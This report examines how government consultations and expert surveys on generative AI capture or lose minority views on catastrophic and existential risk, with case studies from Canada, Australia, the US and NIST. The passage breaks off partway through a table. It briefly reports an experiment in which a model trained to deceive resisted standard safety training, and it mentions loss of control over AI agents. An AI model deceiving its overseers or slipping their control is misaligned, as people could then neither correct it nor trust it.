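# Catastrophic and existential risk in public consultations and expert elicitation on generative AI

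## What is being asked, of whom, and where a view can be lost

Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content, and the term covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. As these systems have spread, governments, companies and researchers have repeatedly asked people what they think of them. For example, a ministry might invite written comments on a draft strategy, a polling firm might survey two thousand adults, or a university team might ask everyone who published at certain conferences to estimate probabilities. Officials and journalists then use the answers in national strategies, safety reports and speeches, usually after reducing them to a percentage or a page of themes.

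Some of these exercises focus on the chance that AI could kill enormous numbers of people, or everyone. In others, the subject never comes up. Part of that difference reflects who answered and what they believe, but a good part comes from how organisers framed, ran and wrote up the exercise, and it takes some care to tell the two apart.

### Consulting the public and eliciting expert judgement

A public consultation is an official invitation to comment on a policy question, open to anyone who chooses to answer. Canada's government held one in 2025 on a national AI strategy. In *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms*, Rowe and Frewer (2005) distinguish three forms of public engagement by the direction in which information flows. In public communication, it flows from the sponsor (the body that commissions the exercise) to the public, as with a leaflet. In consultation, it flows from the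 public to the sponsor, with no formal dialogue. In participation, it flows both ways, and people may change their minds as they talk, as on a citizens' jury. Their use of "consultation" is broader than the everyday governmental one because it also includes surveys and referendums.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgements, often as probabilities, where data are scarce. Regulators use it in fields like environmental health, where they may have to decide about a chemical before toxicological data are available. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol et al., 2010) defends it as one of the few ways to combine scientific knowledge when policy decisions cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Human extinction from AI is close to the most extreme case of scarce data.

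Consultations and expert elicitations should be judged by different standards. A consultation is meant to find out what people want, fear and know from their own lives, and to give them a say before a policy binds them. Participants don't have to be right to deserve a hearing; a warehouse worker who objects to software that times her breaks deserves one because the breaks are hers. An elicitation is meant to find the truth, or the best available guess at it, and in principle one can score the experts on calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

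This matters for anyone who holds a minority view, meaning one that few participants in a given exercise share, however common it is elsewhere. A consultation should record such a view out of fairness, because the people who hold it will also live under the policy, and an elicitation should record it as evidence, because the one dissenter among twenty may know something the others don't. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two chemicals, decaBDE and HBCD, counts it as a strength of the method that it often reveals a wider spread of expert opinion than consensus documents suggest, and that a view held by only one or two people is still heard. The experts on that panel complained, however, that they could tick "very low confidence" but not "I don't know".

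### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, but definitions differ on how large. California's 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models sets the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, or more than a billion dollars of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, set it at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democracy and privacy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that began in 2022, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years.

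One group of experts can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another at 1% without necessarily disagreeing, because they may define catastrophe differently. Definitions can also be inconsistent within a single study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their thresholds might not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The monetary threshold seems even less comparable to the death threshold, since Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people.

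Existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in *Existential Risk*, is the chance of premature human extinction or of "the permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for a desirable future. The word "premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The definition also covers outcomes in which nobody need die, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. An event that killed a million people would be a catastrophe by most definitions but not an existential one, because it would leave humanity's long-run prospects largely intact.

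A poll question about "human extinction" misses part of what philosophers mean by existential risk, while a question about "catastrophic harm" that used California's threshold would include a bad industrial accident. Headline writers tend to use these terms interchangeably.

### Five places where a view can drop out

Rowe and Frewer judge an exercise by how well information gets from the people who have it to the people who need it. A good exercise reaches as many of the relevant people as it can, draws out what they know or think, passes it on with little loss and combines it accurately. A view can be lost at any of these steps. Their account can be extended slightly to include the framing of the question and the published report, where views can also be lost.

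The sponsor first decides what the exercise is about. When a ministry asks how to speed up the adoption of AI, an answer about extinction is off topic. Small changes in wording have the same effect, because "What worries you about AI?" and "What stops your business from using AI?" invite different people to say different things.

Who takes part also affects which views are recorded. An open invitation risks self-selection bias, because people decide for themselves whether to answer. If 40% of submissions to a consultation mention extinction, it doesn't follow that 40% of the country thinks about it. Organisers who choose the participants have more control, but they also have to decide who is relevant, and in an expert survey the definition of "expert" may determine much of the result in advance. Participants' views can still go unheard, as with the citizens' jury member Rowe and Frewer mention,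 who sits through all the sessions and stays quiet.

The answer format can also limit which views are recorded. When respondents must choose from a closed list, which is a fixed set of answers or risk categories, they cannot record a worry that isn't on it. In a referendum, the sponsor learns how many people voted no, but not whether they had the same reason. Rowe and Frewer see the main danger as the sponsor wrongly believing that it has canvassed the appropriate views. Expert views can also be lost when experts can enter only a number, because some of them think the question has no sensible numerical answer.

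A view can next be lost in aggregation, when a rule turns many answers into one figure, ranking or summary. Some of this loss is intended. If nineteen experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and one puts it at 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 3.5%, and neither figure shows that one expert's estimate was far higher than the rest. Survey analysts follow rules that others can inspect, but groups that reach a conclusion through discussion often have no such rules, and Rowe and Frewer describe how dogmatic members can dominate less confident ones. The Delphi panel is meant to prevent this by having experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds.

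Last, drafters can leave a view out of the report, and readers can miss it. A drafter with ten pages for a hundred topics will have to leave material out. One protection is the dissent note, a signed or attributed statement of disagreement that the publisher prints with a collective report, but it doesn't help if the minister's office reads only the executive summary.

To see the five together, imagine Helen, a hospital microbiologist who worries that a future model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus. Her government opens a consultation called "Seizing the AI Opportunity", with twelve questions on skills, investment and adoption and none on severe harm. The ministry advertises it through trade associations. Helen hears of it four days before the deadline from a cousin who sells accounting software, and the colleagues who share her worry never hear of it. The online form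 lets her tick three concerns from a list of eight. None quite fits, so she ticks "misuse" and writes a sentence about engineered viruses in the box for "other". An analyst with 3,000 forms to read files her sentence under "security", with several hundred complaints about phishing emails. Nobody has disagreed with Helen, but officials write in the final report that respondents want better protection from online fraud, and the minister announces money for cybersecurity training.

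### What an absence can prove

A report may not mention extinction because hardly anyone raised it, rather than because somebody took it out. If six of those 3,000 respondents had written about catastrophe, a short summary could fairly leave them out. Omitting 600 would need explaining, though the explanation might still be innocent. For example, all 600 might have sent the same campaign letter and the analysts might have counted it once, which is defensible if they disclose it.

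Checking whether a summary has lost a view requires counting the submissions that express it and comparing that count with the summary. If a government does not publish the submissions, outsiders cannot do this and can only guess whether the view was suppressed.

Comparing the submissions with the report can show what was lost in aggregation or drafting, but not what the question discouraged people from writing or who was never invited to respond. Those losses leave no trace in the submissions, so evidence about them has to come from elsewhere, such as an experiment in which half the respondents get a different wording of the question.

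The early reviews of AI ethics guidelines show how hard it can be to interpret a topic's absence. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and scientific bodies and reported that none of them discussed existential threats or a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). Hagendorff suggested that this was because most of the guidelines' authors came from computer science, where "real" experts generally thought the idea of such an AI rather absurd, but this explanation has become much less convincing since.

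The finding is also slightly overstated. One of the 21 documents, the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, includes a principle on planning for "catastrophic or existential risks". Hagendorff counted an issue only where a guideline gave it a paragraph or more, but he made an exception for guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. At 646 words, the Asilomar list would seem to qualify. The view was in the document and was very likely lost in the coding, so a reader who relied on the review alone would think that nobody had raised it.

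Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, used a finer measure. They scored 112 English-language documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019, on whether each of 25 topics was absent, minor or substantive. Two people coded every document. AGI and existential threats were among the six topics that received the least attention. Organisations that did discuss them mostly called them uncertain or unrealistic, and not a current priority. So some organisations had considered the subject and set it aside, rather than overlooking or hiding it. Schiff and colleagues say the other documents likely left it out because they focused on near-term concerns, but that they cannot demonstrate this.

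### Who is in the minority

By autumn 2026, catastrophic risk from AI was receiving wide attention. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, reported that the head of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wanted the industry to slow down, and that a researcher resigning from the company put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%. Veiga noted that experts still did not agree on how likely any such scenario was.

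Which views can be outvoted or unheard depends on who runs the exercise. In a consultation about growth and adoption, they are likely to be those of people like Helen. When safety researchers run it, they are more likely to be those of sceptics about catastrophe, or of critics who think the harms worth discussing are those already happening to benefit claimants, job applicants and people the police misidentify.

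Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the two research communities behind these positions, AI safety and AI ethics, as competing for public attention and funding in ways that affect which risks governments and firms prioritise and which they sideline. They collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. Ethics researchers had long worked on injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. The two overlapped considerably on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first sorted the papers by conference and laboratory, some of the division resulted from their method. Many people presumably hold both concerns.

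The critics' views can be lost in the same five places. If organisers ask a panel for the probability that AI kills everyone by 2100, a scholar of welfare algorithms can enter a number close to zero or decline to answer. The organisers won't learn from either response what she thinks is wrong with AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh contrast probabilistic models of risk with structural accounts of harm, and organisers who accept only probabilities have chosen the first approach before anybody answers. Inviting both camps doesn't fix this alone, since each may state its priorities without discussing the disagreement.

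Sceptics object most to how experts are recruited. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that people who work in AI have been wrong in most of their predictions, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. If he is right, a survey that treats a job at an AI company as a qualification is selecting less reliable experts. The obvious reply is that these people know the systems best, including some that the public has not seen. Without settling the argument, organisers can publish the answers of industry and non-industry experts separately, so that readers can see whether they differ.

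Critics also differ in how alarmed they are. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, point to AI companies that issue existential warnings about the technology they are building, and argue that ordinary people, who pay for it and sustain it, should demand something better than a promised boost to the economy. Their complaint is about what the public gets in return, and a respondent who shares it could give almost any answer to a question about the odds of extinction.

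## Written government consultations: the questions and the respondents

In a written consultation, officials publish a discussion paper or a notice with questions and a deadline, people send in answers, and a report follows a few months later. What the government learns depends on what it asked and on who noticed the consultation, had time to respond and thought it worthwhile.

### Who hears of it, and who has the time

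*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three government consultations. Australia asked in 2023 about "safe and responsible AI". In 2024, the United States asked about open model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which anyone can download and run once a developer releases them, and Colombia asked about a draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI. Aaronson and Moreno chose these countries partly because their governments publish the comments they receive, which some governments, such as Canada's, do not. For each country, they examined how and when the government approached the public, what background material it supplied, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section of people, who answered, and whether it could show that it had used the answers. They didn't search the submissions for catastrophic risk, so the study is only indirectly relevant to that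 subject, but the obstacles they describe would hinder a consultation on any subject.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 (447 public) | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Firms | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| Universities and think tanks | 15% | 8% | 58% |
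| Non-profits and civil society | 14% | 5% | 4% |

Turnout was tiny: roughly one Australian in 50,000, one Colombian in 700,000 and one American in a million. Self-selection matters more than the low numbers, though. Aaronson and Moreno describe the people who answer such calls as mostly policy insiders, who already have a voice in their capital. (Citizens' panels, whose organisers draw members by lot, are one remedy.)

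Colombia's science ministry released its draft on 27 January, opened the consultation two days later and closed it on 6 February. It posted the call on social media on 1 February, five days before the deadline, without attaching the draft. One respondent reported trouble finding the document. More than half of the 73 respondents came from academia, and about 80% claimed expertise in education, research or innovation. The share of individuals looks low because the form asked people for their sector, so a professor writing on her own behalf counts as academia.

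The American notice stayed open for five weeks, but it contained nine questions with 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few, and some seemed confused by the number and detail of the questions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which ran the consultation, had promoted it mainly through a formal notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. Even so, three-quarters of the replies came from individuals. A third of those individuals were anonymous, and the anonymous respondents argued strongly for open models. Their comments don't establish that the public wants open weights, because people who feared that a released model could help build a weapon had the same right to comment but probably less reason than supporters of open weights to follow the agency's notices.

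The three governments also differed in what they did with the replies. On 21 March, six days before the comment period closed, the American official in charge said in a speech that his agency had "listened to concerns". In its July report, the agency mentioned that it had sought comments but didn't show how they had influenced the report. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after its consultation ended and said that citizens had improved it. Aaronson and Moreno found that the roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked. When they wrote to the ministry, it replied that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated the relevant ones. Australia took five months and then linked some submissions to specific actions, including setting up a temporary group of expert advisers.

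Aaronson and Moreno nonetheless give all three governments the same grade. They find that each informed, consulted and acknowledged the public but that none was "responsive", and they conclude that policymakers aren't really listening. This seems harsh on Australia. It's also hard to tell a government that read every submission and rejected them all from one that read none, unless it gives its reasons.

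### When the submissions stay private

In August 2023 Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, consulted on a voluntary code of practice for generative AI, meant to apply until a proposed law took effect. According to ISED's *What We Heard*, 92 groups and individuals took part through seven roundtables, bilateral meetings and 24 written submissions. The listed participants include two groups that campaign on AI safety (AI Governance and Safety Canada, and the Campaign for AI Safety), as well as Anthropic, four of Canada's big banks, Canadian Tire and several Canadian arts organisations.

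The words "catastrophe", "existential" and "extinction" appear nowhere in the report. The closest it comes is a sentence about security threats, in which some stakeholders stressed cyberattacks on advanced systems and threats that "frontier systems" might pose in the future. (ISED glosses frontier systems as those more capable than the current generation of general-purpose ones.)

A number of respondents wanted the code to apply mainly to frontier systems, and the reason ISED records is alignment with efforts in the United States. An AI safety group could easily have made the same request because it feared those systems, but if one did, ISED recorded the request without that reason.

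Perhaps neither group raised catastrophe, or perhaps both did and the drafters thought two respondents out of 92 were too few to mention. The second explanation is harder to accept because ISED did report that "one stakeholder" thought small firms couldn't manage multiple lines of defence. However, that remark was about how firms would carry out the code, which was what the department had set out to ask about. The government didn't publish the submissions, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

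### Organised submissions in Australia

The Australian consultation allows a better test because one of the organisations that raised catastrophic risk has described its requests. Good Ancestors Policy (GAP), an advocacy group, had read the government's papers and feared that ministers were disregarding existential and catastrophic risks in pursuit of economic benefit. GAP's *Safe and Responsible AI* recounts that its submission called on the government to acknowledge those risks. The submission also asked for work on existing harms, such as misinformation and biased algorithms; participation in international agreements; an Australian AI lab to assess models and build safe ones; and a legal system that holds people accountable when their AIs cause harm.

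GAP ran workshops, in person and online, where people already worried about AI could learn how the consultation worked and get help with drafting. An announcement on a forum for effective altruists, *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), put attendance at about 50 with one session still to come. About 75% of attendees said they were likely to make a submission, and about 70% said they probably wouldn't have done so without the workshop. If both figures are right and attendees did as they intended, the workshops produced between 22 and 35 extra submissions. People often don't follow through on such intentions, but Aaronson and Moreno counted only 161 published submissions from individuals, so even 20 extra would be a noticeable share.

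There's nothing improper in this. Trade associations regularly help their members write submissions, with better funding. But it means that self-selection, which normally works against a view few people hold, can help that view when its holders are organised.

The Australian Government replied in January 2024 with its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), which included part of what GAP wanted. It reported that submissions had raised "catastrophic and unforeseen harms", mostly in connection with the stage at which a model produces its outputs. It listed "systemic risks" from highly capable and potentially dangerous frontier models, and committed to international work on "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI". But its account of the risks doesn't use the word "existential" or "extinction", define "catastrophic", or count how many submissions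 used that term, so a reader can't tell whether "catastrophic" refers to human extinction or to the failure of a hospital system.

The government's immediate priority was also narrower than GAP's. It promised to consider mandatory safeguards for AI in "legitimate, high-risk settings", a phrase that fits robotic surgery and self-driving cars better than an engineered virus. For frontier models, it recognised a need to consider specific obligations but otherwise relied mainly on international cooperation.

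It is unclear how much GAP's efforts contributed to this. Between the consultation and the response, Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement on frontier AI from the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The response cites the summit as one of its sources, and the phrase about risks to humanity appears in a passage about being consistent with the declaration. Diplomacy may have had more influence on how the response treated the subject than the 510 submissions did.

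Putting a topic outside a consultation's scope discourages people from raising it, but if enough of them do, it can still appear in the response. The discussion paper had excluded security, but many people wrote about it anyway, and the response included a separate passage on it.

In September 2024 the government consulted again, on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. According to GAP's *Mandatory Guardrails*, the new consultation paper acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm, including through weapons, and discussed loss of control over AI agents. GAP thought it far more mature than the first. But the comment period was less than half as long, which left GAP too little time to coordinate the views of Australians for AI Safety, the alliance whose open letter it had supported the year before.

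Counts of the individuals who responded in 2023 differ. The government put people writing in a personal capacity at about 20% of submissions, which would be around 100, but Aaronson and Moreno found 161 in the published submissions alone. Confidential submissions could only raise that number, so the two must have classified respondents differently. If analysts can disagree that much about who is an individual, a figure for something as vague as "concern about catastrophe" deserves some suspicion.

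### How copyright swamped everything else

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should include. *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, a page from the federal research office NITRD, says the plan was meant to sustain and enhance "America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. This framing appears to give people who want AI to slow down little encouragement to respond. The government published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and submissions it considered non-responsive.

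The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the responses. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), 9,313 responses, or about 93%, came from individuals, and around 95% of those concerned AI and copyright. Many focused on how AI was affecting artists. More than 90% of the individual submissions were very short and hostile and, in IFP's judgment, had little substance.

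That makes roughly 8,850 people writing about copyright and fewer than 500 writing about anything else. If 100 people had written to warn of engineered pandemics, they would have been more than a fifth of the individuals who weren't writing about copyright but only 1% of all submissions, and a summary would give the 1% figure. The artists had good reason to respond, since they had a concrete grievance and could see who had caused it. But in an open consultation, the share of replies on one subject depends on how many people write about the others, so the share mentioning catastrophe may fall only because more artists responded.

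The thousands of brief complaints also affect how analysts treat other submissions. In response to them, IFP set aside all submissions from individuals and extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations. This was probably the right choice for IFP's purpose of finding usable policy ideas, but it left out recommendations from any experts who wrote as individuals. A careful submission from a retired virologist under her own name, for example, would not be counted.

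IFP tagged 605 of the 4,784 recommendations, about 13%, as concerning evidence of risks. They called for standard tests of models, incident reporting, research on how models work internally, plans for how the government would respond to new evidence of danger, and funding for a federal centre of expertise such as the AI Safety Institute. By comparison, 1,129 concerned infrastructure and 662 concerned talent and education. A recommendation could carry several tags, and a long submission could contain dozens of recommendations, so the 13% isn't a share of organisations. It doesn't measure concern about catastrophe either, since a bank that wants incident reports may be thinking of chatbots that misquote interest rates. IFP noted that the companies that build the most advanced models tended to avoid the topic.

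Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, came closer to measuring that concern. They had a language model assign each comment up to two of six worldviews, including "Safety Advocate", which they defined by its priority on long-term and catastrophic risks. They describe this group as small but tightly knit, with Anthropic its most vocal member. But the group is broader than its definition suggests, since their other main example is Intel, whose contributions concern secure hardware and the protection of private data. The two language models they tested agreed on a comment's worldview about 85% of the time, a respectable rate for large categories but less reassuring for one this small.

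They also told the model to discard comments that were unserious, off-topic or too vague, which removed 485. One of their examples is a comment that called AI "a huckster scam" with no place in America's future. The comment offers little as a policy proposal, but it clearly expresses total opposition, and a filter that keeps only constructive comments will exclude people who reject AI entirely. Another 463 comments were assigned only one worldview. These lacked detailed recommendations, and some demanded a halt to AI development, mostly over copyright, jobs or the environment. A count of people who want a halt would combine these commenters with those who want one because they expect AI to kill them.

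The whole collection is very unlikely to be the representative snapshot of American opinion that Carvão and colleagues call it, because about nine in ten Americans with a view on AI policy would have to think first about copyright.

Artists dominated the consultation by number, but their comments had little influence on the plan that the White House published in July 2025. Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the comments with the plan and found that it didn't mention copyright. They also found no guardrails for high-risk uses, although many organisations had asked for them. The plan did support work on evaluating AI systems and on understanding them well enough to control them.

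### Ruling speculative risks out of scope

Organisers usually narrow the subject without saying so, through the title or the questions, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stated its limits explicitly. In July 2024 it published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI for companies that want to manage their risks and a companion to its general framework. The guide's overview of risks covers only those for which empirical evidence already exists. It leaves out, for example, "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems" (GAI stands for generative AI).

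That exclusion wasn't in the draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) that NIST opened for comment in April, though the surrounding paragraph, about how hard some risks are to estimate, was. The draft's entry on how people and AI systems work together also covered misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. It cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to deceive and standard safety techniques then failed to correct it. In the final version of that entry, NIST kept over-reliance on AI and emotional entanglement with it but dropped misalignment and deception.

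NIST asked for glossary terms, for views on whether to sort the draft's 12 risks into categories, and for ways to combine or trim the recommended actions. It did not ask whether the list was missing any risks. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, answered the question about categories. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) proposed six more risks, including loss of control, in which people can no longer meaningfully direct AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They also wanted developers to adopt a safety policy for catastrophic risks, with a commitment to pause when their precautions are inadequate for a model's capabilities.

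The same comments contain the best argument for a sentence like NIST's. Murray and colleagues urged the agency to define the scope of its list and to state a time frame, such as the next 12 or 24 months, or longer. NIST then defined its scope in a way that excludes the most serious risks they had proposed. It isn't known whether NIST did this in response to their comments.

The rule has good arguments behind it. A company can test whether its chatbot leaks personal data, but it's less clear what a compliance officer should do about a system that doesn't exist yet. The draft already contained hundreds of recommended actions, which was too many even for Murray and colleagues. Without a standard of evidence, NIST would need another way to choose which imagined disasters to include, and would probably include those with the most persistent advocates. Opponents of regulation worry about this too.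 Carvão and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in its comments on the AI Action Plan, objected to "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear". People who study biased hiring software also have reason to like the rule, since it keeps attention on harms that somebody can document. NIST also promised that future versions might add risks as evidence appeared.

The main objection is that for some risks, the evidence comes only with the disaster itself. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. By that definition, a one in a thousand chance of a million deaths is as serious as the certainty of a thousand, but a rule based only on evidence for the event leaves out its severity. Defenders can reply that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten million, and that a large enough death toll will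 dominate the calculation whatever probability someone invents. The rule discards usable information if expert judgement can narrow that range, but leaving such risks out of a practical guide looks sensible if it can't.

The precautions Murray and colleagues wanted don't depend much on settling this. A developer can decide in advance which capabilities would make it stop, and test for them, even if people disagree about how likely those capabilities are to appear.

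NIST also applied the rule unevenly. The first risk on its list is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in a passage that begins "In the future". NIST noted there that studies had found existing language models to be of minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine in planning a biological attack, but it kept the risk and advised monitoring it. It removed misalignment, even though at least one experiment supported that risk. Researchers had deliberately trained the model in that experiment to deceive, so it didn't show that a model would become deceptive by itself, but the studies of biological attacks hadn't shown much danger either. If NIST could keep a future weapon on the list because it would be so terrible, then it was already taking severity into account.

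Promised updates protect a minority view only if the people making them are looking for new dangers. The AI Action Plan did order a revision of the general framework a year later, but, as the IAPP reported, the purpose was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

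## How thousands of responses become an official summary

When Canada's government consulted on a new national AI strategy in October 2025, it received far more responses than a few officials could read, so it used language models to sort them. It also published the responses, which it hadn't done after its 2023 consultation on generative AI. Outsiders can compare what people wrote with what officials reported.

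### What Canada asked, and who answered

According to ISED's official summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 participants sent in about 64,600 answers to 26 questions over 30 days. That is fewer than six answers each on average, so most participants must have skipped more than half of the questions. About 83% wrote as individuals.

The questions came under eight headings: research and talent, adoption, commercialisation, scaling up Canadian companies, safety and public trust, education and skills, infrastructure, and security. Most were about how to get more AI, such as "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Two gave people worried about catastrophe a fairly natural place to raise it. One was about emerging security risks and future threats. The other was about how to build public trust while addressing the risks of AI, a wording that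 makes risk sound like mainly a problem for public trust.

A group of civil society organisations and individuals objected in an open letter to the short deadline, slanted survey questions and the make-up of the government's expert Task Force. Legal scholar Scassa recounts in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the group announced a boycott of the consultation and later set up its own People's Consultation on AI. Scassa points out that ISED's summary doesn't mention the dispute.

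### How the models sorted the answers

ISED analyzed the responses with SimpleSurvey, survey software that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment, and with what ISED calls a classification pipeline. In the pipeline, language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages, checking that the categories made sense and that the pipeline had "at least a 90% success rate" in assigning responses to them. Drafters then used the output to write the summary, sometimes copying it word for word.

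ISED also looked for unusual views, which many governments don't claim to do. It consulted outside research experts, who suggested how to use the Task Force's reports to help refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". But ISED doesn't explain what makes a minority opinion meaningful or say which ones it found. If the reports guided the search, a worry that no Task Force member had raised may have been harder to find.

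There is a good case for using models here. At two minutes an answer, one person would need more than 2,100 hours to read everything, which is over a year of full-time work, and their later classifications would deserve little trust. Even Attard-Frost, whose article *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* is very critical, accepts that automation has a place in large consultations, but objects to the secrecy. ISED didn't disclose its prompts, its criteria for classifying answers or how its reviewers checked them. It also didn't explain how it measured success, so the 90% figure is hard to interpret.

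### What the summary omits

ISED's account of what it heard doesn't contain the words "extinction", "catastrophe" or "existential", or mention the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems. The closest it comes is a call from non-governmental organisations for "threat containment policies", taken from the 300 or so papers and letters that people sent in addition to the questionnaire. Under security, ISED reports concerns about misuse in sensitive sectors, misinformation and weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The accompanying web page, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, lists four "key risks": bias, privacy, job loss and environmental impacts.

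Some of the 11,300 participants probably wrote about extinction, but there doesn't appear to be a published count of how many did. ISED (2026) released the responses as an open dataset on 2 February, so anyone could make a rough count. They would have to decide whether to count participants or answers. If 300 participants each raised catastrophe in one answer, they would make up 2.7% of participants, but those answers would make up less than 0.5% of all answers.

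The Canadian technology news site BetaKit searched all the responses for its own lists of keywords on some other subjects in *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. Words about economic growth appeared in 35% of responses, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. ISED had given no such figures, and BetaKit suggested that productivity might matter less to respondents than the summary implied.

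BetaKit's counts measure the words people used, not the opinions they expressed. Someone who wrote that privacy rules were hurting her start-up would probably be counted as worried about ethical harms. A more important limitation for studying catastrophic risk is that BetaKit took its four themes from the government's summary. Its counts can correct the emphasis the summary gave those themes, but they can't show whether the drafters left out another subject, such as catastrophic risk.

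BetaKit asked the minister's office how the pipeline had weighted its classifications. A spokesperson didn't comment on the weighting, but pointed to the published summary and data file and said the government was continuing to strengthen its engagement with underrepresented groups and regions.

### Disagreement that turned into consensus

ISED put the Task Force's work through the same process. The 28 members wrote 32 reports, and in *An Illusion of Consensus* the law professor Michael Geist compared these with the official summary. He uploaded all 32 to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and areas of disagreement. Some experts wanted to regulate quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. Geist found that the summary presented trust as an objective everyone shared and left out the experts' blunter remarks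 about how slowly Canada was moving.

An obvious weakness of Geist's method is that he also relied on language models. He asked them for disagreements, and a model will usually supply some when asked. The reports are public, though, so readers can check his account. He wasn't looking for views on catastrophic risk, but his comparison is still relevant to them. If a summary can leave out differences between 28 appointed experts, a view held by a few dozen anonymous members of the public is at least as likely to be left out.

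Scassa noticed a similar loss between the body of the summary and its conclusion. In the body, ISED reports calls for strict regulation of generative AI, penalties for non-compliance and strict liability laws. In the conclusion, she found, these calls had mostly shrunk to "regulatory clarity", streamlined frameworks and a "general consensus" in favour of measures such as audits and certification. She thought the consensus rather convenient, since the government was probably moving in that direction anyway. However, she gave ISED credit for disclosing its use of AI and promptly publishing the data, without which critics like Geist would have had much less to analyse.

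The government launched the finished strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), the AI minister, Evan Solomon, writes that it reflects the voices and concerns of the people who took part. The government also notes that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but doesn't attribute the figure to the consultation. The figure appears in a passage of the strategy about why Canadians have been slow to adopt AI, where the government concludes that the main constraints are low literacy and low trust. A free course on how to use AI might not address the concerns of someone who thinks it threatens humanity.

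The strategy includes some work on severe risks. The government promises $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will track emerging risks and evaluate models. To protect Canadians from cyber and national security threats, it also plans to work with the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. A later statement, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), describes security and safety as "paramount". But Geist (2026), in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, observes that the government has no plans for AI-specific regulation and will rely on privacy and online safety laws instead.

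It's hard to know whether respondents who feared a catastrophe had any influence on the $50 million. BetaKit reports that Solomon had also met with Anthropic to discuss Claude Mythos, a model the company said could expose weaknesses in secure systems. That meeting could easily have had more influence than the responses.

### How an accurate classifier can miss a whole theme

A 90% accuracy target doesn't protect rare views. Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 responses, of which 30 warn of catastrophe. Its classifier files the other 970 correctly but puts all 30 warnings under "security" or "other". Its accuracy is 97%, yet officials will see no sign that anybody mentioned catastrophe. The classifier could misfile another 70 responses and still meet the target.

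The useful measure here is recall, which is the number of responses on a theme that the classifier found, divided by the number that were really there. In this example it is 0 out of 30. Compare this with a classifier that finds 27 of the 30 but also files 50 unrelated responses under catastrophe:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
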